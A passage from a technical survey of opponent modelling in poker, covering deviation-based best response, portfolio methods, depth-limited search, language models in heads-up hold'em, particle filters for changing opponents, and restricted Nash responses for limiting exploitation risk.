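Ganzfried and Sandholm wanted a method that needed no expert and no records of past play. Their program, Deviation-Based Best Response, starts from an approximate equilibrium and changes it only as far as the opponent's observed behaviour requires. It works as follows:

1. Before the match, the program computes an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game in which similar hands share a group, called a bucket.
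2. During play, it counts the opponent's actions at each point in the betting and combines these counts with the equilibrium frequencies, which have the weight of five observations.
3. Working from the start of the hand, it estimates how likely the opponent is to hold each bucket, given the betting so far.
4. At each point, it looks for a strategy close to the equilibrium that produces the estimated frequencies.
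5. It computes a best response to the resulting model.

The fourth step is to work out which hands the opponent raises with. Suppose the opponent holds each of four buckets equally often and can only raise or call. In equilibrium, a player would raise half the time, but this opponent raises 30 per cent of the time. Ganzfried and Sandholm's preferred version, weight shifting, removes raises first from the buckets raised least often in equilibrium. Another version minimises the sum of the squared changes. The table compares both versions with an opponent who raises without regard to the cards.

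| Bucket | Equilibrium | Weight shifting | Least squares | Random raiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongest | 100% | 100% | 75% | 30% |
| good | 70% | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| medium | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| weak | 10% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Overall raising rate | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of the strongest bucket after a raise | 50% | 83% | 63% | 25% |

The last three columns fit the observed frequency equally well but require very different responses to a raise. A third version minimises the sum of the absolute changes. In this example, that sum is the same for the weight-shifting and least-squares answers, so either is a valid solution. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program took whichever solution its solver found first.

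The program played the equilibrium for the first 1,000 hands and then recomputed its model and response every 50 hands. Each match had 3,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the players then repeated these hands with the seats and cards swapped and no memory of the first half. Besides the folding and random opponents mentioned earlier, the program faced a player who always calls, one who always raises, and three entrants in the 2008 and 2009 computer poker competitions. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose these three because they had performed worst. Results are in small bets per hand.

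| Opponent | Equilibrium | Weight shifting | Absolute changes | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always calls | 0.582 | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| always raises | 0.791 | 1.391 | 0.878 | 1.143 |
| GUS2 (2008) | 0.636 | 0.807 | 0.609 | 0.721 |
| Dr. Sahbak (2008) | 0.665 | 1.156 | 1.153 | 1.027 |
| Tommybot (2009) | 0.552 | 1.054 | – | – |

These averages include the first thousand hands, before the program began exploiting its opponents, so the weight-shifting version must have won about 1.3 small bets per hand from Tommybot over the last two thousand, more than twice what the equilibrium strategy won. It also beat GUS2 by a larger margin than any entrant in the 2008 competition had.

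Against GUS2 and the player who always raises, however, the win rate fell for several hundred hands after the program began exploiting, before rising. The program had played the equilibrium strategy for a thousand hands, and that strategy rarely makes some of the bet sequences that the new strategy used, so the program had few observations of how these opponents responded to them. Because it waits a thousand hands, the program would never start exploiting a person who plays only 200.

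Ganzfried and Sun (2016) describe the model as a single mixed strategy rather than a posterior over many. For the current hand, a single strategy would be enough if it were the posterior mean, because the best response to the mean is the BBR. The frequencies in the second step are means of Dirichlet distributions, but the program assumes how to divide them among the opponent's hands. It can't correct this assumption because it doesn't use the cards revealed at showdowns. A full posterior would give some weight to the random raiser in the table, and more after each showdown in which the opponent had raised with a weak hand.

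The program also does not measure how uncertain its estimates are, so it responds to a 37 per cent raising rate in the same way whether the estimate comes from ten observations or a thousand. Ganzfried and Sandholm acknowledge that a strong opponent might be able to exploit the program heavily, and they suggest exploiting only opponents the program is already beating comfortably.

### Estimating the value of a few responses

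In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013), Bard, Johanson and colleagues describe a program with a small portfolio of counter-strategies computed in advance. During the match, the program estimates how much each would win against the current opponent. They call this an implicit model because the program represents the opponent only by these estimates, without estimating the opponent's strategy. The number of estimates does not depend on the size of the game.

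Bard and colleagues built the portfolio using records from the 2010 computer poker competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each of 13 programs and every card visible. For each program they computed a robust response, a strategy designed to beat that program without losing much to other opponents. The same calculation produced a mimic, a strategy that imitates the program where the records contain enough data.

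Bard and colleagues then used the mimics as test opponents to select a smaller portfolio of four responses. They added one response at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the portfolio's total winnings against the 13 mimics, assuming that it used its most profitable response against each. This procedure guarantees at least 63 per cent of the value of the best portfolio of the same size.

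During a match, the program mixes the responses using a modified version of an algorithm called Exp4. The weight of response i is proportional to

exp(η × estimated total winnings of response i),

with η = 0.025, except that no weight falls below 2 per cent. A posterior over candidate strategies has a similar form, with the logarithm of the likelihood in place of the winnings. The posterior favours strategies that predict the opponent's actions well, whereas Exp4 favours responses that make money.

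Winnings are a very noisy guide, as the slow learning of Exp3 in Kuhn poker showed, so Bard and colleagues extract more information from each hand. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way had they been different. The program can therefore work out what it would have won with every other private hand, given the same betting, and also what it would have lost by folding earlier. It weights each imagined result according to how likely each response was to produce that betting, compared with the mixture it actually played. One hand thus updates the estimates for the whole portfolio. This works only if the mixture sometimes takes every action that any of the responses would take, which is the reason for the 2 per cent minimum. (Imagining other private hands can introduce a slight bias when the opponent's cards stay hidden, but Bard and colleagues expect it to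 be small.)

They first tested the program on the mimics in matches of 3,000 hands. The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Strategy | Four mimics matching the small portfolio | All 13 mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 369 | 174 |
| One fixed response to the four programs' combined data | 683 | 275 |
| Small portfolio, playing one response at a time | 680 | 275 |
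| Large portfolio, 13 responses | 660 | 290 |
| Small portfolio, 4 responses | 733 | 293 |

Over all 13 mimics, the two portfolios did about equally well. The small one won more from the four mimics that matched its responses but less from the other nine, about 98 thousandths per hand compared with 126 for the large one. The large portfolio contained the same four responses, but extra responses make learning slower. The 2 per cent minimum weight for each response also leaves less for the best one, at most 76 per cent in the large portfolio compared with 94 per cent in the small one.

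The fixed response learns nothing during a match, yet in both tests it achieved about 85 per cent of the small portfolio's gain over equilibrium play. Most of the portfolio's gain therefore came from preparing for a population of computer programs, and the rest from identifying which one it was playing. Much the same was true of the Bayesian players in Leduc hold'em.

Bard and colleagues then used the server of the 2011 competition, which still had almost all of that year's programs. They replaced their own entry in the heads-up limit hold'em event that rewarded total winnings with each portfolio in turn. Their original entry had finished third, winning 224 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The small portfolio came first with 317, clearly ahead of the actual winner, Calamari, which had 277 in the recalculated results. The large portfolio also came first, with 290 to Calamari's 275, but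 this lead was within the margin of error.

This is the strongest result for exploitation in full-scale limit hold'em, because the portfolio contained no responses to the 2011 programs. The field was not entirely new, though, since four of the 17 opponents (Sartre, Slumbot, LittleRock and GGValuta) share names with programs in the 2010 records. Bard and colleagues don't report how the fixed response would have done against this field, so it is unclear how much of the 93-point improvement on their own entry came from learning during the matches.

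### Responding to a known strategy in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players choose the size of their bets, which makes the game far larger still. Recent research on games this large has mostly studied how to respond to an opponent model, assuming that the model already exists.

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, compute an approximate best response during the hand. Their program repeatedly searches only a few actions ahead, assuming that the opponent follows the model. Beyond that range, a value function estimates what each position is worth if both players then play an equilibrium.

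They tested the method against Slumbot, a well-known no-limit program, using a copy of Slumbot's strategy as the opponent model. The method won 1.774 big blinds per hand, give or take 0.137. An older method that assumes no further betting after the next action won 1.388, and one that trains a separate neural network for each opponent won 1.259. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. So even a strong program can lose heavily to an opponent who knows its strategy, though 200 hands against Slumbot are far too few to learn it.

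A search that assumes equilibrium play later in the hand can't plan for mistakes the opponent makes there. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) address this by having the program choose among a few complete strategies for the rest of the hand at the last position it considers. The program estimates how each strategy would do against its model of the opponent by playing out sample hands.

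In Leduc hold'em, one opponent always checks or folds in the first round and always bets or calls in the second. Against it, the 2021 method won 1 chip per hand, presumably by betting at once and taking the ante. The new method won 2.3, which requires letting the opponent stay in the hand and bet in the second round. Against a version of this opponent that folds to bets in the second round, the 2021 method won 1 and the new method won 4.2. Against 1,000 random strategies the difference was small, 2.54 to 2.48.

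All the poker tests in that paper used Leduc hold'em. The large game was Battleships on a five-by-five board. The opponent avoided firing at one corner until the end, and the program correctly put a ship there. In both games the program received the opponent's strategy instead of learning it.

The learned exploiters of 2026 have not been tested in Texas hold'em either. Murgoci and colleagues tested theirs in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and Caen and colleagues in Leduc hold'em. Li and Huang check each strategy by searching the complete game for a best response to it, which limits them to games of about that size. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (Yi and Yi, 2025) describes a no-limit program that starts with an equilibrium and adapts to its opponents, but the paper's main finding is about which algorithm produces the best baseline strategy, not how much the adaptation wins.

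### Language models at the table

Large language models can read a record of past hands as text, so they can adapt to an opponent without a special modelling algorithm. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) set ten models against each other in heads-up no-limit hold'em for a total of 900,000 hands. They divided the matches into episodes of 100 hands, and in each episode the models could see all previous hands. Both players' cards became visible after every hand, even after a fold, which removed the main difficulty of learning from real poker. They instructed the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent.

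The best model, GPT-5.2, won 0.466 big blinds per hand, and the worst, GPT-5 mini, lost 0.949, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. These figures reflect both general skill and adaptation to opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the success of a third model, Grok 4, mainly to exploiting weaker opponents. It reraised 57 per cent of its opponents' opening raises, far more than any other model. A fixed aggressive style would also win a lot from weak players, so this is not evidence that Grok 4 learned anything about them. Hiding the past hands from the models, as Murgoci and colleagues did in Leduc hold'em, would separate adaptation from general skill.

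*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports results for language models against Slumbot, but each model played only 100 hands. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, won 2.8 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 won 0.1. The margin of error after 100 hands would be about 1 big blind per hand even in limit hold'em, which has smaller swings, so the ranking means little.

### What each method gives up

In 2025, Ganzfried still described the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited". The methods that work in Texas hold'em each avoid a different part of the problem, and their differences matter most against an opponent with a specific weakness, such as someone who bluffs too often on the river but otherwise plays well.

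After a few of these bluffs, the 2005 Bayesian player's estimate of how often the opponent bluffs would rise but remain uncertain. But its prior has a single bluffing parameter for all rounds, so it would also start calling too much in the earlier rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program would detect the extra bets on the river and could keep its estimates for the other rounds unchanged. Without using the revealed cards, though, it would attribute most of the extra bets to good hands and might fold more often when it should fold less.

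Bard and colleagues' program would shift towards whichever of its four responses was winning the most. If one of them called more on the river, the program would profit without estimating how often the opponent bluffs. If none did, more evidence wouldn't help, because the program can't create a new response during the match. The depth-limited methods could compute almost exactly the right response, but only if someone supplied the bluffing rate.

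The last two approaches could be combined, since each supplies what the other lacks. A program could estimate the opponent's strategy from the betting and the revealed cards, then pass the updated estimate to a depth-limited search after every hand. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý designed their method to accept a model that changes during play, and its value function doesn't need retraining for each opponent. They did not test it with a learned model, and after a few hundred hands most of such a model would still depend on the prior.

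## Opponents who change their play or build a false image

Most of the methods described so far assume that the opponent uses one strategy for the whole match. But top human players commonly change their style radically many times in a match, according to *Game Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect Information Games* (Billings et al., 2004), the paper that introduced Vexbot.

People apply the word "deception" to three things in poker that a modeller has to treat differently:

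- A bluff can be part of a fixed strategy. Someone who bets one jack in three hides the card but not the habit, and a stationary model can learn that rate like any other.
- A player can drift or adapt during the match, with no intention to mislead. The early hands then describe a strategy that the player has abandoned.
- A player can build a false image, playing one way early to invite a response and then switching to whatever beats it. Poker players call the impression a "table image" and the change "switching gears", according to Bard (2008), in *Using State Estimation for Dynamic Agent Modelling*.

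The last two are hard for an observer to tell apart. A false image can even arise by luck, as Ganzfried and Sun point out. A player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate has a 13 per cent chance of not bluffing with any of their first five jacks, and may then play more loosely after noticing how cautious they look.

### How a confident posterior lags

Suppose a modeller in the first seat of Kuhn poker always passes at first, so the only question is whether to call a bet with the queen. Suppose also that both cards become visible after every hand. The modeller starts with a flat prior for the opponent's bluffing rate ξ. The opponent bluffs with 10 per cent of the first 40 jacks and 60 per cent of the later ones. If the bluffs come at exactly these rates, the estimates are as follows:

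| Jacks since the change | All hands weighted equally | Old hands discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Calling is right when ξ is above 1/3. With equal weights, the estimate exceeds 1/3 only after 34 more jacks, or about 102 hands, and the wrong folds cost 13.6 antes in the meantime. A modeller starting with the flat prior would have called immediately.

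The posterior is also too narrow to reveal the error. When the estimate reaches 1/3, its standard deviation is only 0.05, so the true rate is five standard deviations away. The lag grows with the amount of data collected before the change. After 400 jacks at the old rate, the correction would take about 350 more.

### Discounting old hands

The simplest remedy, which Vexbot uses, is to shrink the old counts whenever a new observation arrives. The program multiplies every count for that situation by a factor h, then adds 1 to the count for the action just observed. With h = 0.95, the latest observation eventually has 5 per cent of the total weight and the last 20 have nearly two-thirds. The right-hand column of the table uses this factor. The estimate crosses 1/3 after 11 jacks instead of 34, which cuts the loss to about 4.4 antes.

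Discounting old hands means that the estimate eventually stops improving, even against an opponent whose play never changes. With h = 0.95, it never becomes more accurate than an ordinary average of 39 observations. If an opponent bluffs with a constant 25 per cent of jacks, random variation will push the estimate above 1/3 about a tenth of the time, however long the match lasts. The resulting wrong calls with the queen each lose little on average, so the total loss is only about half an ante per 100 hands. In Kuhn poker, this seems a small loss to accept for protection against opponents who change their play.

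Discounting old observations is probably a worse tradeoff in Texas hold'em, where a program has too few observations of most situations to discard any. Vexbot also shrinks its counts for a situation only when that situation comes up again, so an observation from a rare situation keeps its full weight for thousands of hands, even if the opponent's play has changed completely since.

Bard objects that forgetting discards the pattern of change itself. If an opponent alternates between two styles, the old hands contain the best available description of the style that is about to return. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes programs that keep such records. One of them, BPR+, stores a model of each strategy it has met so that it can reuse the model if the opponent returns to that strategy. BPR+ detects a change by a fall in its own performance, but poker winnings are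 far too noisy for that to work quickly. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that such methods also need the opponent to keep the same strategy for several episodes between changes.

### A particle filter for Kuhn poker

Southey and colleagues had suggested handling change with a prior that describes how strategies move. Bard and Bowling (2007), in *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker*, did this for a modeller in the first seat of Kuhn poker. Their program represents its beliefs by 1,000 particles, each of which is a candidate strategy: one value for η, the rate of calling with the queen, and one for ξ. It assumes that the opponent avoids obvious blunders, and works as follows:

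1. Before the match, the program draws the particles at random from all possible pairs (η, ξ).
2. For each new hand, it moves the particles according to a motion model, which is an assumption about how the opponent's strategy changes.
3. It weights each particle by the likelihood of the hand under that strategy.
4. It resamples, drawing 1,000 particles from the weighted set with replacement, so that likely strategies multiply and unlikely ones disappear.
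5. It plays a best response to the average of the particles, which is the Bayesian best response (BBR).

When a hand ends in a fold, each particle's weight is the likelihood of that fold. If the modeller bets the king and the opponent folds, a particle with η = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with η = 0.8 gets 0.6, so on average the first will have three copies for every two of the second.

Bard and Bowling tried two motion models. In the switching model, the opponent switches to a random new strategy with probability ρ after each hand. In the drifting model, both rates change after every hand by small random amounts with standard deviation σ.

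The motion model makes the speed of learning depend on how surprising the evidence is. Return to the opponent who bluffed with 4 of their first 40 jacks, and suppose that they now bluff with the next three in a row. The last column of this table allows a 1 per cent chance that the opponent switched to a random strategy just before the first of these bluffs:

| Bluffs in a row | Equal weights | Discounting, h = 0.95 | Possible switch |
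|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

After three bluffs, the probability that the opponent has switched strategy has risen from 1 to 49 per cent, and the modeller starts calling. The old strategy still has a probability of 51 per cent, so the estimate can return to it if the bluffs stop. Discounting can't do this, because it blends old and new hands into a single average.

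Moving the particles also keeps the sample varied, since resampling only copies existing particles. Bard and Bowling found that, for this reason, it could help to model even a stationary opponent as changing slightly.

### Learning how fast the opponent changes

A modeller will rarely know ρ or σ, so Bard and Bowling's second version, a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, estimates them during the match. Rao-Blackwellisation replaces part of a sampling calculation with an exact one. Here the program still samples strategies, but it keeps an exact distribution over the rate of change for each particle.

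For switching, this distribution starts as Beta(1, 30), with a mean of about 3 per cent. Before each hand, the program draws ρ from the particle's own distribution and uses it to decide whether the particle jumps. It then adds 1 to the first parameter if the particle jumped, or to the second if it did not. After 100 hands, a particle that has jumped once has Beta(2, 129), with a mean switching rate of 1.5 per cent, while one that has jumped ten times has Beta(11, 120), with a mean of 8.4 per cent.

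When the program copies a particle, it copies the particle's record too. If the opponent changes often, particles that have jumped often tend to fit the recent hands better, and the estimated rate rises. The drifting version works the same way, but records the squared distance each particle has moved.

### Results against fixed and moving opponents

Bard and Bowling first compared the basic filter with the method of Hoehn and colleagues, which explores for 50 hands and then stops learning. The filter used a stationary motion model and had no exploration phase. The table gives total winnings over 200 hands, in antes, against six fixed opponents:

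| Calls with the queen (η) | Bluffs with the jack (ξ) | Particle filter | Explore, then exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 4.3 | −9.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 18.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | −2.7 | −9.0 |
| 0.17 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 10.6 | 16.0 |

The filter averages 5.4 antes and the older method 1.3, while an equilibrium strategy would lose 11.1 and a perfect response would win just under 11. In his thesis, Bard also made the filter stop learning after an exploration phase, as the older method does, and its results were then similar to those of Hoehn and colleagues. The gain therefore seems to come from learning throughout the match, and the filter itself may contribute little. Bard found that when learning continued throughout the match, an exploration phase helped against only two of the six opponents, the ones who call with 17 per cent of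 queens or bluff with 67 per cent of jacks. Balanced exploration happens to do better than equilibrium play against both.

The main experiment used one stationary opponent, four who switched strategies and four who drifted. The switchers changed every 500, 100, 20 or 10 hands on average, and the drifters had σ between 0.005 and 0.1. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and Bard and Bowling repeated each match 5,000 times. An equilibrium strategy loses about 56 antes in such a match. A fixed best response to the average opponent, who calls and bluffs half the time, breaks even, so a modeller has to make a profit to show that it has learned. Against the stationary and switching opponents, a player who always knows the current strategy wins about 83 antes, which is the upper limit.

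With the correct motion model, the filter won money from all nine opponents, including the one who switched every ten hands. It can win with inaccurate estimates as long as they fall on the right side of the thresholds more often than not.

A wrong assumption about how often the opponent switched could wipe out the profit. In the worst case, the program treated an opponent who switched every 20 hands as stationary and lost almost 22 antes, which was still much better than equilibrium play. Part of the loss probably came from resampling particles that never moved, because when Bard turned resampling off for the stationary model, the program never lost as much as 8 antes with any wrong rate. Always assuming one switch every 100 hands gave the best average result against the switching opponents.

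Learning the rate did slightly better than this guess on average, and considerably better against the fastest switcher. It also limited the losses when the program assumed the wrong kind of change. Treating switchers as drifters, or drifters as switchers, never cost more than 9 antes compared with using the correct model. A combined model that allowed for both kinds of change came reasonably close to the correct model against every opponent.

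These are good results for a game with two unknown rates. Bard found that 250 to 500 particles were nearly as good as 1,000, but the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The expert's prior for Texas hold'em has ten unknowns, and neither study tested the method in that game.

### When the change depends on the modeller

All nine opponents changed at random, whatever the modeller did. Bard also tested the filters against Exp3, the algorithm that chooses among complete strategies according to their past winnings. Every filter lost money, though far less than an equilibrium strategy would have. This was a mild test of adaptation and involved no deception. Exp3 began by calling and bluffing half the time, and a best response to that strategy breaks even. After 1,000 hands, a player who knew its probabilities throughout would still have lost only 5 to 8 antes,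 so Exp3 had improved little.

A deceiver chooses when to change by watching the modeller. In the simplified Kuhn example, where the modeller always passes at first, the modeller's winnings per hand are:

| Opponent with the jack | Modeller folds the queen | Modeller calls with the queen |
|---|---|---|
| never bluffs | 0 | −1/6 |
| always bluffs | −1/6 | +1/6 |

Suppose the opponent doesn't bluff for 120 hands, or about 40 jacks, and then bluffs with every jack. During the first 120 hands, the opponent breaks even instead of winning the usual 1/18 of an ante per hand, which costs 6.7 antes. A modeller who weights all hands equally then keeps folding the queen for about 60 more hands, and the opponent wins 1/6 of an ante per hand instead of 1/18. The extra profit is also 6.7 antes, so the opponent gains nothing overall. This is because the modeller folds only while the overall bluffing rate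 is below 1/3, and folding is the right response to that average.

With better timing, the trick earns the opponent 1/6 per hand, three times the equilibrium amount. The opponent knows their own cards and can therefore calculate the modeller's estimate. They bluff whenever it is at or just below 1/3, and the modeller folds the queen. The bluff raises the estimate, so the modeller starts calling, but the opponent doesn't bluff with the next two jacks and every bet the modeller calls is a king. The record still contains one bluff for every three jacks, exactly as in equilibrium play.

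The modeller's estimate of the average is correct here, and discounting old hands would not help. The opponent can exploit the modeller because a best response to the estimate is predictable. Thompson's response instead acts on a strategy drawn at random from the posterior. With it, the modeller would call about half the time whenever the estimate was near 1/3, and the opponent would gain almost nothing from timing.

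Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, analyse this kind of manipulation for learners who, in the long run, do at least as well as any single fixed strategy would have. They describe the best play against some of these learners as a control problem, in which a player steers the learner's next actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes the learners' mistakes to the memory built into their algorithms. In some games, a player who exploits this memory can win more than by committing to the best strategy in advance. Two-player poker is not one of these games. It is zero-sum and one of the fixed strategies is an equilibrium, so the learner earns at least the game's value in the long run. A modeller who plays a best response to simple counts has no such guarantee, as the Kuhn example shows.

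To predict a deceiver, a modeller would need a motion model in which the opponent's next strategy depends on what the modeller has revealed. Bard explains that this requires adding the modeller's own bets and shown cards to the filter's calculation, which he left out because his opponents ignored them. Each particle would also have to include what the opponent believes about the modeller. The expert's prior for Texas hold'em already has five parameters for these beliefs, but they stay fixed during a match. The modeller would also need to know how real players change in response to what they see, which Bard suggests learning from records of human play.

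In related work outside poker, *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) models how an opponent's strategy changes as the opponent learns. This should help against an opponent who improves in a regular pattern, but a deceiver who knew about the model could imitate that pattern.

Even a perfect model of the deceiver would not be enough if the modeller maximised winnings one hand at a time, because each action also affects what the opponent will believe and do later. Bard calculates that planning d hands ahead in Kuhn poker requires a tree of 16^d nodes, which is about a million for five hands and a trillion for ten.

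Southey and colleagues set this problem aside in 2005 because they considered modelling opponents who learn, and deceiving them in turn, difficult even in very small games. They wanted to be sure they could model stationary opponents first. That order was sensible, but the first step may have taken longer than they expected. Ganzfried was still working on fixed opponents in 2025, and his convergence theorem does not cover an opponent who changes.

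## Limiting losses when the opponent model is wrong

A model can be wrong because the opponent has changed strategy or built a false image, because of ordinary bad luck with the cards, or because the prior was poor. The modeller usually can't tell which has happened until the error has cost money, so the methods in this section limit the losses from a wrong model whatever the cause.

### Small errors and large exposure

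Suppose the modeller acts first in Kuhn poker and the opponent calls with the queen at the equilibrium rate. The opponent bluffs with 30 per cent of jacks, but the modeller estimates 36 per cent. The best response to that estimate is to call every bet with the queen and never open with the king. This strategy loses 0.067 antes per hand, whereas an equilibrium strategy would lose 0.056 and the best response to the true rate would lose 0.044. An opponent who noticed the modeller's strategy could stop bluffing, and the modeller would then lose 0.167 per hand. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.111, ten times the extra 0.011 it loses to the actual opponent compared with equilibrium play.

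Ganzfried and Sun prove that small errors in the opponent model reduce expected winnings only slightly. Let M be the most a player can win or lose in a hand, and N the number of the opponent's pure strategies. If the model's probability for every pure strategy is within ε/(MN) of the true one, any given strategy's expected winnings against the model differ by less than ε from its expected winnings against the real opponent. A best response to the model therefore has expected winnings within 2ε of those of a best response to the opponent's true strategy.

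The bound is consistent with the high exploitability because it covers only opponents close to the model, while exploitability is measured against the worst possible opponent. The winnings change smoothly as the opponent's strategy changes, but the best response can change abruptly. When the estimated bluffing rate crosses 1/3, the modeller goes from folding every queen to calling with every queen, for a tiny expected gain. In a larger game, this can happen at hundreds of information sets at once. If the model is close to an equilibrium, many actions are nearly equal in value, but a best response still picks one with certainty each time. When Li and Huang computed best responses to several opponents in Leduc hold'em, the response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips per hand.

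The bound also requires a very accurate model. The second player in Kuhn poker has 64 pure strategies, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 antes would require every probability to be correct to within 0.00008. The payoff formula allows larger errors, since an error of 0.05 in the bluffing rate changes the winnings by at most 0.017. But a model of a Texas hold'em player is still far from accurate after 200 hands.

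In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how best responses fare against the wrong opponent in limit hold'em. They typically recorded five million hands of a program's play, built a model by counting its actions in a simplified game, and computed a best response to the model. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand from A60. It lost to all seven other programs in the test, by 472 on average. (Folding every hand loses 750.)

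Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were nearly the same, differing only in how long the equilibrium-finding algorithm had run. The response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the correct response won 106 and an equilibrium strategy won 70. Using a nearly correct model lost no money, as the continuity bound suggests, but it eliminated almost all of the advantage over equilibrium play.

### The price of exploitation

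A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. McCracken and Bowling proposed in 2004 that a modeller choose the ε-safe strategy that wins the most against the model.

In Kuhn poker, the payoff formula gives the possible gain and loss from each such choice. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent never bluffs, and the modeller starts from the equilibrium strategy with γ = 1, which calls with a queen two-thirds of the time. Calling less often gains against an opponent who never bluffs, but loses twice as much against one who always bluffs. With a budget of ε = 0.05, the modeller can reduce the calling rate from 0.67 to 0.52, which gains 0.025 antes per hand if the model is right. If the model instead predicts that the opponent always bluffs, the same budget gains 0.10 antes per hand. The gains differ because the break-even bluffing rate is 1/3, so an opponent who never bluffs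 is half as far from it as one who always does.

No strategy can take full advantage of a correct opponent model without risking losses when the model is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows this for matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins 1 if the choices match. A player who wins an average of λ when their belief about the opponent is right must lose at least λ when it is exactly wrong. In poker games larger than Kuhn poker, the profit gained per unit of added risk varies and is usually highest for the first units.

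### Restricted Nash responses

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly is impractical in large games, and McCracken and Bowling had applied the direct method only to rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues found an indirect method, the restricted Nash response, which is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p. At the start of each hand, a chance event hidden from the modeller decides whether the opponent must follow the model or can play freely. The response ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 to a best response to the model at p = 1.

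When the model never bluffs in Kuhn poker and p is below 2/3, the restricted Nash response is just an equilibrium strategy, because the opponent is free often enough to bring the overall bluffing rate back up to 1/3. Above 2/3, the opponent can no longer do this, and the modeller folds every queen to a bet. The restricted Nash response is then (α, β, γ) = (1/3, 0, 1). It wins 1/18 of an ante per hand from the model, as much as any strategy can, and its exploitability is 0.222. A best response that never bluffs with the jack wins the same amount from the model but has an exploitability of 0.278.

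Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less can win more from the model. Let σ be the restricted Nash response, ε its exploitability and v the value of the game. A free opponent will choose whatever is worst for the modeller, so σ earns

p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε)

in the modified game. Any other ε-safe strategy earns at least v − ε from the free opponent. If it also won more from the model, it would do better than σ overall, and σ would not be an equilibrium strategy for the modified game.

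The same expression limits the risk. An ordinary equilibrium strategy earns at least v in the modified game, so σ must too. If g is the amount by which σ beats v against the model, then

ε ≤ g × p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the modeller never risks more than it stands to gain, but at p = 0.9 it may risk up to nine times as much. The actual risk is often much lower than the limit. Milec and colleagues combined restricted Nash responses with their depth-limited search and tested the combination in Leduc hold'em against strategies produced by stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm early. At p = 0.5, the exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

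In the Texas hold'em tests, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each opponent so that exploitability was close to 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. They could compute exploitability only in the simplified game, and it may differ in the full game. The table gives winnings in the full game, in the same unit. The last two columns are averages over the seven programs that the response was not designed for.

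| Program modelled | Equilibrium against it | Restricted response against it | Best response against it | Restricted response against the others | Best response against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 37 | −167 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 32 | −63 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 7 | −472 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 11 | −318 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 | 52 | −11 |
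| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | 50 | −30 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | 57 | −2 |

Against the three S programs, the restricted responses won nearly as much as the best responses, or slightly more. Against A60 and A80, they achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over equilibrium play, since a budget of 100 is small compared with the mistakes those programs make. When the model is wrong, a restricted response can still do worse than equilibrium play. The one designed for A60 averages 7 against the other seven programs, while an equilibrium strategy would average 51, a modest difference compared with losing 472.

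Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that chose among four counter-strategies according to their winnings, an early version of the portfolio that Bard and colleagues later used. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that none of the four had been designed for, the player with restricted responses won more than an equilibrium strategy did, while the player with best responses did poorly. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot later computed restricted responses faster in small games by examining only a sample of the game tree at each step (*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, 2011).

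Ganzfried and Sun consider it too conservative to prepare for an opponent who plays the most damaging counter-strategy whenever free to do so. They prefer to allow for opponents who differ slightly from the model. This is reasonable when the opponent has fixed habits and the model is well supported. It offers little protection against someone who has created a false impression of how they play, because their next strategy could be as far from the model as the rules permit.

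### Trusting the model where there is data

Using a single p assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable, but a modeller may have seen the opponent's first decision thousands of times and never seen most of the later ones. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that this can undo the benefit of a restricted response. Their test opponent, based on an aggressive program called Orange, was close to an equilibrium, and even a perfect response within their simplified game could win only 0.028 bets per hand from it. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable.

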